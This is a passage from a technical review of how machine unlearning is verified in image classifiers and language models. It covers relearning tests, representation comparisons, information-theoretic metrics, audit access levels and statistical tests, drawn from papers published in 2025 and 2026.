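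Methods that train on chosen wordings, such as gradient ascent and NPO, mostly suppressed only those wordings. A statistical test on held-out probes detected remaining knowledge in 77% to 87% of their candidates. Methods that edit the weights more directly, such as by subtracting the change from training on the forget set alone, also made the model forget other wordings, but they damaged its knowledge of the facts it was meant to keep.

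This test compares the four forgotten facts with invented facts that no model was trained on. It measures how much the loss on each fact changes from the base model to the candidate, then checks whether the changes for the forgotten facts rank suspiciously low. The test can only reject a candidate if it has enough comparison facts. With four, there are only 70 ways to divide the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is above the threshold of 0.0025, which corrects for up to 20 candidates per cell, so the test could never have rejected anything. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. In a separate check, it rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

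Passing the test is a weaker result than matching the reference, because the test checks only for remaining knowledge. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% were demonstrably close to the never-learned level.

### How much retrained references differ

To define "close", Yang and Yeung measured how much retraining varies. They trained the reference three times in one cell per family, and the results differed because low-precision arithmetic makes training on their hardware slightly random. For each family, they took the 90th percentile of the gap in held-out loss between runs across individual facts. The median over the five families was 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability, with a range of 0.82 to 2.92 nats.

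The average shortfall of 2.82 nats is three times the median noise but slightly less than the noise in the Qwen family. The noise figure describes large gaps on single facts, which can go either way, while the shortfall is an average over many facts and cells, so the Qwen comparison does not show that the shortfall is due to chance. For a single fact in a Qwen model, however, a gap of this size may be due to retraining alone. The noise estimate also relies on only three runs per family.

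Comparison with the retrained reference also showed that the certification thresholds were badly chosen. Yang and Yeung had planned to certify a candidate if it passed the test on held-out probes, had a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to be kept, and was within 0.5 nats of the original model's other predictions after relearning the forgotten facts. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three conditions, but the retrained reference met them in only 1 of the 45 cells. Even the original model, which had learned the facts to be kept, had a loss below 0.5 nats on them in only 4 cells.

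They then set new thresholds relative to the reference and its noise. With these thresholds, 38 candidates in 15 cells passed, but 29 of them were Qwen models, which had the widest tolerance because of their high noise. Four passed when the strictest family's tolerance was applied to all. In the 15 cells, the candidate that looked best on trained wordings was on average 5.17 nats away from the reference on held-out probes, while the candidate chosen by the new standard was 0.80 nats away. The paper acknowledges that the 0.80 figure is low partly by construction, because the new standard selects for closeness on those probes.

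The paper also reports that methods designed to restore the earlier predictions come about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO. However, it measures this closeness on trained wordings, a criterion that the paper itself discredits. One of the restoring methods, which retrains all the weights towards the base model's predictions on the forget set, did well in that comparison, but none of its candidates passed the new standard.

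The test on held-out probes also has limits on more realistic data. On TOFU, it rejected every candidate for all three seeds. The retrained Phi-1.5 model has a loss of only 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 nats on entirely new questions, because it learned what such answers look like from the data on the other authors. Unseen questions are therefore a poor substitute for the retrained reference when a model can partly infer the removed facts from the remaining data.

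All these tests rely on the assumption that nobody designed the candidate to pass them. When Yang and Yeung suppressed the answers but left the knowledge in place, the resulting model passed all the output tests in 12 of the 45 cells.

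## Models that match in outputs but differ inside

A tiny network with two weights, a and w, computes f(x) = a·w·x. The original model has a = 1 and w = 3. An unlearning method sets a to 0, so the unlearned model outputs 0 for every input. A retrained model that never saw the forget set has a = 0 and w = 0.1 and also outputs 0 for every input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two models. Both models then train for one step on the removed sample, which has input 1 and target 3, using the loss ½(3 − a·w)² and step size 0.1. The gradient for a is proportional to w, so a rises to 0.9 in the unlearned model but only to 0.03 in the retrained one. Their outputs for the removed sample are then 2.7 and 0.003.

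The unlearned model still had its useful weight, so further training only had to reactivate it. A *relearning test* checks for this kind of leftover by training an unlearned and a retrained model further on the same data and comparing how fast the removed content returns. The test needs the retrained model as a baseline because almost any model improves with more training. The proof by Golatkar and colleagues implies that if the two models' weights had the same distribution, their relearning times would too, but matching outputs don't guarantee this.

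### Output-matched language models

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for this effect in real networks. Their original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 1 billion tokens of English web text and 1 billion tokens of Korean. The retrained reference had the same architecture but was trained only on the English text. They trained two more models, called students, to reproduce the reference's token probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the reference fell close to zero.

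Next they trained both students and the reference on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original training. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and kept the best Korean result at each point in training, so that no model would seem resistant just because one learning rate suited it badly. The student that started from the original weights relearned Korean much faster than the other two models at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the reference.

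A second experiment tested arithmetic in a model with 300 million parameters. The original model was trained on all four operations and solved about 87% of problems, both in addition and subtraction and in multiplication and division. The reference model was trained on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division. After the same matching procedure, the student built on the original model again recovered multiplication and division much sooner than the other two models. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's behaviour while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

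The two students had the same targets and ended with nearly the same outputs, so their starting weights are the most likely cause of the difference in relearning speed. However, KL divergence is an average, so a value near zero could hide rare but informative differences in the outputs. The faster student had also trained on more text in total, which might help it learn anything faster. But the student with random initial weights had trained on about twice as much text as the reference and relearned no faster, which counts against that explanation.

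This result contradicts the assumption behind datamodel matching, that matching outputs is enough. With perfect predictions of the retrained model's outputs, that method would produce the faster student, which fails the relearning test. However, Georgiev and colleagues removed at most a few hundred images in the experiments described earlier, whereas here the forget set was all the Korean text, which made up half of the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a capability, predicting Korean, came back quickly, but not that anyone could recover a particular Korean document.

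Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the old weights survived. They first unlearned Korean with a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set uninformative. They then mixed the resulting weights w_u with random noise N,

w_damaged = (1 − α)·w_u + α·β·N

and trained the damaged model to reproduce the outputs it had before the damage. With α = 0 the weights stay as they were, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. The more of the old weights they destroyed, the more slowly the removed capability returned, although all versions were trained towards the same outputs. Repairing the damage also took more compute. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning about as well as retrained ones, for 60% to 80% of the compute. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

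### Removed images that return without being shown again

In the Korean experiment, the relearning data itself taught Korean. A stricter test continues training on only the retain set, so none of the additional training data comes from the forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*.

In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose a forget set of 500 atypical aeroplane pictures, which models usually get wrong unless they train on them. A retrained model classified just under half of these correctly. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, brought the original model's accuracy down to about the same level. The researchers then trained every model on the retain set for ten more passes. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the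 retrained model's stayed at about 50%.

The unlearned models probably didn't recover just by labelling every doubtful picture "aeroplane", although doing so could give 100% accuracy on this forget set. A second experiment used 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, and many unlearned models again recovered to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy remained very low. The researchers also saw recovery with a larger network, with CIFAR-100 and with higher-resolution photographs.

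The retrained model did not learn these pictures from the retain set alone, so the unlearned models must have kept some information specific to the pictures. A plausible explanation is that the original weights fitted the retain and forget sets together, and that training on the retain set pulls a slightly altered model back towards those weights. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with test images that the model had never trained on, which is consistent with this explanation.

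The effect depends on the forget set. The retrained model was already almost perfect on typical pictures and on randomly chosen ones, which are mostly typical, so there was little to recover. An evaluator who tests relearning on a random forget set may therefore see no difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one, even if the unlearning method fails on the few unusual pictures.

The outputs of these models also matched less closely than those of the language models. Siddiqui and colleagues matched only accuracy, and KLoM or U-LiRA might have detected the problem before any relearning. The experiment shows that it is unsafe to judge unlearning by matching accuracy alone, but it does not test models whose full output distributions match.

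In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran relearning tests on language models with TOFU's invented authors, and used a retrained model as a control. They measured extraction strength, which is how readily a model completes the forgotten answers word for word. The table gives averages over the three forget-set sizes for a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

| Model | Before relearning | After training on the retain set | After training on the forget set | After training on both |
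|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |

RMU pushes a model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction. Before relearning, the RMU model looked successful because its extraction strength was slightly below the retrained model's and its general usefulness was about the same. Training on both the forget and retain sets then raised its extraction strength to about nine times that of the retrained model after the same training. Training on the retain set alone had a smaller effect than it did for images, but it still more than doubled the RMU model's extraction strength and hardly changed the retrained model's.

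### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict well which models would relearn, without running the test, from the Euclidean distance between the unlearned and the original weights. Random relabelling and SCRUB moved the weights only a little, and their models recovered almost completely. Methods that penalise large weights moved them further, and their models resisted better. The researchers then designed two methods to move the weights away from the original, one by adding noise and the other by rewarding distance. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy.

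An unlearned model's distance from the original model differs from its verification error, which measures how far it is from a retrained model. In the earlier example of the mean, the original model has w = 5 and the retrained one has w = 3. A model at w = 7 is 2 away from the original, as the retrained model is, but it has moved in the wrong direction and is 4 away from the retrained model. A large distance from the original therefore suggests that a model has left its old solution, but doesn't show that it has moved closer to the retrained one. The advantage of this distance is that an evaluator can compute it without retraining.

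Their second predictor was *linear mode connectivity*. It mixes the original weights w_o with the unlearned weights w_u,

w(t) = (1 − t)·w_o + t·w_u, with t from 0 to 1

and checks whether accuracy stays high along the way. If it does, the two models are linearly connected. If it drops in between, a barrier separates them, much like the loss barriers that Speck and Shepard measured between training runs. The retrained model had a barrier between it and the original, even though both had started from the same initial weights. SCRUB's model had none, and it relearned easily.

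Distance between the weights was a more reliable sign of resistance to relearning than the barrier was. One method was designed to create a high barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and its models resisted relearning less well than those from the two methods that increased distance.

Chen and colleagues object that distance ignores which weights have moved. Adding enough random noise moves a model arbitrarily far from the original, but it also ruins the model. Distance can fail to separate good models from bad ones even when all of them are usable. In the 3-billion-weight experiment, NPO and RMU both moved the weights by about 1.5, but after training on both sets their extraction strengths were 0.281 and 0.755.

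Their alternative compares where the weights changed with where the forget set uses the network. For a weight W_ij that connects input channel j to output i, they define two importance scores:

F_ij = |W_ij| · (activity of channel j on the forget set) / (activity of channel j on the retain set)

R_ij = |W_ij| · (activity of channel j on the retain set) / (activity of channel j on the forget set)

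Let D be the list of squared weight changes. The *forget-retain alignment gap* is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is cosine similarity. A high value means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The reasoning behind it is that the gradient of W_ij contains the activity of channel j as a factor. If a channel is nearly silent on the retain set, further training on the retain set hardly moves its weights, so a change made there survives. The argument is weaker when the relearning data include the forget set, which activates those channels again.

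Chen and colleagues tested both predictors on 30 unlearned models, leaving out ruined ones. A good predictor should have a strongly negative rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength after training on both sets. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the six models from their own unlearning method, which uses the same importance scores, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

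Part of this advantage probably comes from separating two families of method. Pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, had far higher FRAG scores than methods that adjust all weights slightly. The authors acknowledge that FRAG ranks the second group only coarsely. For instance, it scored RMU slightly above NPO, although RMU's model relearned far more. The authors' pruning method resisted relearning, keeping extraction strength down to 0.147 after training on both sets, but it left the model less useful. Before relearning, the model's usefulness was only 0.50, compared with 0.66 for the retrained model.

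### Paths between unlearned and retrained models

Earlier work had found that linearly connected models tend to rely on similar features. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) therefore mixed the weights of unlearned language models with those of retrained models, instead of the original, and measured forgetting scores on TOFU along the path between them. Only NPO showed a smooth connection to the retrained model. The other unlearning methods did not, even when the models at both ends of the path were equally useful.

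They take this as a sign that most methods reach acceptable outputs by a different mechanism from retraining. This is hard to judge without a path between two retrained models for comparison, because training randomness alone can create barriers. NPO's model also relearned more than the retrained one in Chen and colleagues' tests, so a smooth path to a retrained model does not guarantee that an unlearned model will resist relearning as well as a retrained one.

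Cheng and Amiri also connected pairs of unlearned models by curved paths. The path between two models unlearned with RMU on MUSE's news articles was fairly smooth, and the memorisation scores hardly changed along it, but the privacy score PrivLeak swung between about −100 and +100. PrivLeak comes from a membership test on outputs, so here the outputs show a difference in privacy between models in the same low-loss region of weight space.

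A third set of paths ran from the original model to the unlearned one. Word-for-word recall of the forgotten text fell early on these paths, before the ability to answer questions about it did. An unlearning run that stops early may therefore remove the exact wording but leave much of the knowledge, which is one reason to use held-out probes.

### Comparing internal representations

Weights are hard to compare because hidden units can change places. One way around this is to compare a network's *representations*, the values its hidden units take for given inputs. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold one model's values, with a row for each image and a column for each hidden unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Let Y hold another model's values for the same images. Then

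CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖ )

The table XXᵀ records how similarly the first model represents each pair of images, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. Suppose the first model has a single hidden unit, with values 1, 1 and −2 for three images. A second model with values −2, −2 and 4 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it also gives the first two images the same value and the third a different one. A model with values 1, −2 and 1 groups the first and third images instead, and its CKA with the first model is 0.25. Reordering the hidden units does not change CKA.

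Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used CKA to examine ResNet-50 networks after unlearning 100 random classes of the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. All the unlearned models had representations closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, although several methods produced accuracies close to the retrained model's. The researchers got similar accuracies and representations when they applied the methods to the last layer alone, which suggests that the methods mostly adjust that layer even when applied to the whole network.

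When the forgotten classes are chosen at random, the original and retrained models have similar representations, with a CKA of 0.88. If a forget set includes one breed of dog, the retained breeds teach the network nearly the same features. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 classes most similar to the objects in another image collection, which left fewer classes in the retain set that could teach the same features. On this harder test, pseudo-labelling, the best method on random classes, still had accuracies close to the retrained model's, but its representations matched less well. The gap widened as the number of removed classes grew from 100 to 300.

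These comparisons don't report how similar retrained models are to each other. On one of the other collections, pseudo-labelling had a CKA of 0.92 with the retrained model, and the untouched original had 0.90. Without knowing how similar two retrained models would be, we can't tell whether 0.92 is a failure.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, supplied such a range. They removed one class from CIFAR-10 and trained ten retrained models with different seeds, which took about one hour on a single GPU. They compared the last hidden layer, just before the classifier's final step, using six measures:

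- CKA on the forget set, and CKA on the retain set.
- The direction in which the average representation moved away from the original model's, compared with the direction in which retraining moved it, again on each set.
- CKA on the forget set along the direction in which retraining moved the representations, and CKA in all the remaining directions.

Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between 0.91 and 0.94 on the retain set but between 0.78 and 0.84 on the forget set. Independently trained models evidently represent a class less similarly if they were not trained on it, so a single CKA threshold for both sets would be misleading.

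The researchers then resampled the ten models 10,000 times to see how much each range depended on which models they had trained. They counted an unlearned model as different if it fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples. Six of the seven unlearning methods failed on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, failed on four and was inconclusive on two. An eleventh retrained model, which had played no part in setting the ranges, served as a control to check that the test doesn't reject every new model. It passed on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, where it fell outside the range in 18% of the resamples.

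SCRUB moved the average representation of the forgotten class in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. But it also disturbed the representations of images in the retain set, which it was meant to leave alone. Its cosine similarity there was −0.28, while pairs of retrained models had values between 0.44 and 0.65.

Yong and colleagues describe several of these methods as successful at the output level, but the outputs did not closely match those of a retrained model. On a membership test, the retrained control scored 26%, SCRUB 40%, and two other methods about 5%. Yong and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but 5% also deviates from the control's 26%. A stricter output comparison might therefore have rejected some of these models without examining their internals.

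They also prove that outputs can match exactly while representations differ. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and the classifier reads only the first. A model could set the second unit to 1 for every removed photograph and to 0 for all others. Its outputs would match those of a model without this mark, but anyone who could read the second unit could identify the forget set. ResNet-18 has 512 units in this layer and ten classes, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the logits. The proof shows that such marks are possible, but it does not show that unlearning methods produce them.

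### The information difference index

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a deliberately superficial unlearning method, *head distillation*, to see whether the usual output tests would detect it. The method freezes every layer except the last and trains that layer to reproduce the original model's outputs with the forgotten class ruled out. The earlier layers keep exactly the weights they had learned from the forget set.

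On CIFAR-10, the procedure took about six seconds. The resulting model never predicted the forgotten class on the forget set, and its test accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained model's. Among six methods, it came closest to the retrained model on a membership test and second closest in Jensen–Shannon divergence. But the divergence was still 0.52, which is large if the published values use the usual scale from 0 to 1. The experiment is convincing evidence that a superficial method can rank first on common output scores, but weaker evidence that it would pass a careful output comparison.

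To measure what remains in the earlier layers, Jeon and colleagues use mutual information, which expresses how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Z_ℓ be the representation of an image in layer ℓ, and let Y be 1 if the image belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. For each layer they estimate I(Z_ℓ; Y) by training a small network to predict Y from Z_ℓ. The *information difference index* (IDI) is

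IDI = Σ_ℓ [ I_unlearned(Z_ℓ; Y) − I_retrained(Z_ℓ; Y) ] / Σ_ℓ [ I_original(Z_ℓ; Y) − I_retrained(Z_ℓ; Y) ]

If the sums over the layers are 1.3 for the original model, 1.1 for the retrained one and 1.2 for the unlearned one, the IDI is 0.5. An IDI of 0 means that the unlearned model's layers distinguish the forget set as well as a retrained model's do, and 1 means that they distinguish it as well as the original's. Negative values mean that the method has removed more than retraining would. In practice the sums include only the later layers, because the earlier ones hardly differ between the original and retrained models.

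Head distillation has an IDI of exactly 1 because it leaves these layers unchanged. In tests that removed one CIFAR-10 class, SalUn, which adjusts only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored 0.94. In the same tests, random relabelling scored 0.83, gradient ascent 0.33 and SCRUB −0.06. The values depend strongly on the task. When the forget set was random images, gradient ascent scored 0.92 and random relabelling 0.08.

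Because the IDI adds up signed differences, an excess in one layer can cancel a shortfall in another. It also measures only how well a representation distinguishes the forget set from other images, so a method can make the forgotten class as hard to distinguish as retraining does and still arrange the images differently. SCRUB's IDI is close to 0, which suggests that it resembles retraining, but Yong and colleagues found its representations well outside the range of retrained models. Both experiments removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, although they used separate implementations.

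### Internal difference and recoverability

Defenders of output comparison can reply that an unlearned model may differ internally from a retrained one without letting anyone recover the removed samples. This reply has some merit, since many internal differences are harmless and others may be unrelated to the forget set.

Detecting the forget set from a network's internal activations is weak evidence that the network was trained on it. Jeon and colleagues applied a membership test based on internal activations to a model retrained without the forgotten class, aeroplanes. The test still identified aeroplane images 95% of the time. Aeroplanes look different from cats and trucks, so a network trained only on the other nine classes still represents aeroplanes differently.

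Comparing with the retrained model corrects for this. Jeon and colleagues replaced the last layer of each model with a new one and trained it on 2% of the original training data, keeping the earlier layers fixed. With the retrained model's layers, the new classifier recognised at most 41% of test images from the forgotten class. With layers from models unlearned by random relabelling, SalUn and one other method, it recognised over 82%. Those layers had therefore kept features that make the class easy to recognise again, though the test does not recover the removed photographs.

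Yong and colleagues ran a similar *probe*, which trains only a new last layer on all the original data. They also ran a relearning test with five images of the forgotten class and recorded when a model recognised 90% of new images from that class.

| Model | CKA with retrained models (forget set) | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class | Passes over the data until recovery | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
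|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75% | no recovery in 3 runs | – |

SSD and POUR-D differed from the retrained models in practice as well as internally. Both recovered the forgotten class sooner than any retrained model and remained far more accurate on the other classes. Each method had only three runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. SCRUB's quick recovery means little, because its 0% accuracy on the other classes suggests that it had begun to give every image the forgotten label.

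The result for Amnesiac supports the reply. Its representations were the least similar to a retrained model's, and the probe detected the forgotten class well, yet the model did not relearn the class within the time allowed. So neither a low CKA with the retrained model nor a successful probe is enough to predict relearning. The test used only five images and one procedure, so the model might still relearn the class under other conditions.

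The results of Siddiqui and colleagues on atypical pictures are harder to dismiss, because correct answers returned for the removed pictures without further training on any of them, and did not return in a retrained model. If the woman's photograph were as unusual as those pictures, someone with the weights and the retain set could restore the age model's correct answer for it. This would not reconstruct the photograph, but it would show that unlearning had not fully removed its influence on the model.

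## What an auditor with limited access can check

The woman who asked the company to remove her photograph can query the age model, but she probably can't see its weights. She therefore can't compute a verification error, compare internal representations or run a relearning test. She has only the model's outputs, and no retrained model to compare them with. A regulator or an appointed auditor may get more access, but what they can check also depends on what the company gives them.

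### Levels of access

Gulati and Wunder distinguish three levels of access, each of which includes the one before. At the lowest level, an evaluator sees only the outputs or losses of the released model. An authorised auditor also has the original model and can measure how the response to each sample has changed. A white-box auditor also sees the weights and gradients. Rerunning training is a separate requirement because it depends on having the data and the training procedure.

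| Auditor | What this auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Someone querying the released model | Whether it reveals removed content, including in answer to held-out probes; whether a membership test separates removed samples from suitable unseen ones | Whether a retrained model would answer differently |
| Authorised auditor with the models before and after deletion | Whether the loss changed more on removed samples than on retained ones | Whether retraining would have caused the same change |
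| Auditor with weights and gradients | Also the direction of the weight change, internal representations and the speed of relearning | What a retrained model would show on the same tests |
| Auditor who can rerun training | How far the outputs are from those of retrained models; whether a membership test gives the right result on retrained models | Whether the company followed the same procedure for the released model |

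More access doesn't always make a test better. Gulati and Wunder retrained language models without some of their fine-tuning texts, then tried four ways to pick out the deleted texts from the retained ones:

- the loss in the retrained model alone;
- the change in loss between the original and the retrained model;
- the cosine similarity between the gradient of a text's loss and the overall change in the weights;
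- the ratio of the squared lengths of the text's gradients in the two models.

The change in loss and the cosine similarity did best, with AUCs between 0.994 and 1.000, and neither was consistently ahead. The gradient ratio did worse, although it takes the most compute. Gradients therefore gave no clear advantage over the two models' losses, which an auditor can obtain without seeing any weights.

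An AUC near 1 can still go with many false accusations if deletions are rare. If π is the share of deleted samples, t the rate at which the auditor flags deleted samples and f the rate at which the auditor flags retained ones, the share of flags that are correct is

π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts have been deleted, and an auditor flags 200 texts and gets 196 right. The auditor has caught 98% of the deleted texts (t = 0.98) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 800 retained ones (f = 0.005), so 98% of the flags are correct. With the same error rates but only one deleted text for every 100 retained ones, only 66% of the flags would be correct. For the two best methods, Gulati and Wunder project between 37% and 79% at this ratio. These false flags are a problem for someone searching for unknown deletions, but less so for an auditor who already knows which photograph the request named.

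### Black-box tests that need the training procedure

In many of the experiments described earlier, evaluators queried the unlearned model as a black box, but they could interpret its outputs only because they had trained the models themselves. KLoM needs 100 retrained models, U-LiRA needs models that have unlearned the same sample, and FADE needs outputs from a retrained model. Training these models requires the retain set and the training code, and U-LiRA also requires the forget set and the unlearning method.

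A "black box" audit can still give the auditor a lot of access. In the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, which gives lower bounds on ε, the auditor sees only the outputs of the unlearned model, but also reruns training and unlearning on chosen data as often as necessary and knows the initial weights and the order of the data. The only things hidden from the auditor are the choice of forget set in the run under test and the random noise within each run.

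For the uncertified methods, the auditor used 50 runs to learn what to expect and ten more to test its guesses. For the certified methods, the auditor used 1,000 runs of training and unlearning before the 100 test runs, because there are 20 ways to put three of six batches into the forget set and learning what to expect for each took 50 runs.

No member of the public could run this test. Even an auditor who can run it will be testing models trained for the audit, not the model the company released. If the company told the auditor that it unlearns for ten passes over the data but stopped after one on the released model, the auditor would not find out from the test.

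### A test of whole subsets without retraining

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that needs no retrained model and no knowledge of the training procedure. It judges whether a group of several hundred samples looks more like training data or like unseen data. They assume that training on a group of samples makes the model's outputs for those samples statistically dependent, because the samples shaped the same weights. The test has four steps:

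1. Split the group into two random halves of n samples each, and record the model's activations in the last layer or the one before it.
2. Compute the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence between paired observations.
3. Shuffle the second half 200 times and recompute the HSIC each time, which gives a distribution of 200 values.
4. Do the same for a reference group of known training samples and one of known unseen samples. If the group's distribution is closer to that of the unseen samples, the test counts the group as forgotten.

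The formula is

HSIC = Tr(K·H·L·H) / (n − 1)²

where K lists how similar the activations are for every pair of samples in the first half, L does the same for the second half, H subtracts averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal. The similarity of activations a and b is exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2σ²)). By default, σ is the square root of the number of activations in the layer.

The test often works, but probably not for the reason given. Shuffling breaks up any pairing between the halves, so the average HSIC over all possible shuffles is about (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)/n, where k₁ and k₂ are the average similarities within each half. With 500 samples per half, this average is 0.00032 if both similarities are 0.6 and 0.00018 if both are 0.7. The test therefore seems to detect that a model spreads training samples out more than unseen ones. The paper's proof of dependence does not support the original explanation,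 because the argument that makes three of its four terms zero also makes the fourth zero.

Zhang and colleagues checked the test on retrained models, for which they knew the right answer. The table gives F1 scores for forget sets of 10% of the training data. A perfect test scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5.

| Images and network | Groups of 400 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
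| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN (a simpler network) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SVHN (house numbers), AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The test also depends on how long the model has trained. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.69 after a tenth of the training and 0.95 after four fifths. Membership tests likewise tend to work better on overfitted models.

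They then tested unlearned models using groups of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from the forget set. "Unroll" is the method from *Unrolling SGD*, and the membership test is a simple one based on confidence.

| Method | Accuracy on the forget set | Success of a membership test | Groups counted as forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random relabelling | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
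| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that random relabelling unlearns well and that Unroll hardly unlearns at all, a difference that the membership test does not reveal. Their conclusion about Unroll is convincing, but the one about random relabelling is not, because the relabelled model still classifies over five percentage points more of the forget set correctly than the retrained model does. In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, models unlearned by random relabelling also recovered almost completely with further training. Training on wrong labels may simply reduce the spread that the test measures.

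The test can fail in other ways. On the sparsity models it scored only 0.62 for groups whose status was known, so its result for that method means little. Results for SalUn varied by about 22 percentage points between runs. In one setting, the two reference groups did not differ as expected, which left nothing to compare the target with. The results are also unstable when σ is too small. Zhang and colleagues note that the test may classify ordinary forgetting, caused by further training on other data, as unlearning.

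The test can't check a single deletion request, because one photograph can't be split into halves. An auditor with a large forget set still needs the model's activations and two reliable reference groups, which the company usually has to provide. The unseen group must also resemble the removed samples, or the test can fail as Gulati and Wunder's membership test did on BookMIA.

### Comparing the models before and after deletion

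Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could offer the person who requested a deletion. They define *auditability* as how well a provider who holds both the original and the unlearned model can separate the requested data from the retained data. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens, they compute

G(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ_t [ log p_original(y_t) − log p_unlearned(y_t) ]

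where each probability takes the question and the preceding tokens into account. If the original model gives every token of a requested answer a probability of 0.6 and the unlearned model gives 0.06, G is 2.3. For a retained answer whose tokens go from 0.6 to 0.55, G is 0.09. Auditability is the AUC for separating requested from retained answers by their G.

They repeat this with three other measures of the difference between the models and report the best of the four results for each method. This favours the methods, because the measures can disagree completely. For gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, three measures gave an AUC of 1 and the fourth gave 0.

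Tiwary and colleagues scored eleven unlearning methods on auditability, forgetting, retained knowledge and leakage. Leakage means that an outsider who sees only the answers can tell questions about the data whose removal was requested from similar questions about people who are not in the training data. No method did well on all four. On TOFU's largest forget set, with a Llama model of 3 billion weights, eight methods passed the auditability threshold of 0.95. Gradient ascent scored 0.54, CEU 0.70 and SatImp 0.76. SatImp scored a perfect 1 with 8 billion weights, so the verdict can depend on the size of the model.

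High auditability shows that the model changed most on the data requested for removal, but not that it changed as it would have under retraining. For example, GapWiden, the first stage of the paper's own method, trains the weakly auditable models further, aiming for a G of at least 6 on the forget set, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. In the earlier TOFU example, the original model gave the true answer a probability of 0.60 per token and a model without the facts gave it 0.40, so G would be only 0.41. GapWiden therefore improves the audit score by moving the model away from the result of retraining.

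The second stage, GapVeil, hides this gap from users. The original model drafts an answer, and the system computes G for it. If G is too high, the original model drafts again, up to three times, with the content words of the rejected draft blocked. If no draft passes, the user gets the one with the lowest G. On TOFU's largest forget set with the 8-billion-weight model, this raised the average leakage score from 0.75 to 0.99 and the score for retained knowledge from 0.63 to 0.96, where 1 is best. On MUSE's news articles, retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38, because GapVeil also rejected answers that the model was supposed to keep.

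These scores measure only the filtered answers. The original model still writes every draft, and its stored weights retain everything it learned from the data that the person wanted deleted, so good scores do not show that anything has been removed from the weights. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights could in theory use the widened gap to extract that data.

They also write that even retraining "cannot demonstrate unlearning to an external observer". They don't test this claim, but it is plausible for someone who can only query the released model. For example, the woman can't tell whether a correct guess of her age comes from her photograph or from other people's. The claim doesn't apply to an authorised auditor. G is the change in loss that Gulati and Wunder measured. In their experiments, it separated deleted from retained texts almost perfectly after retraining.

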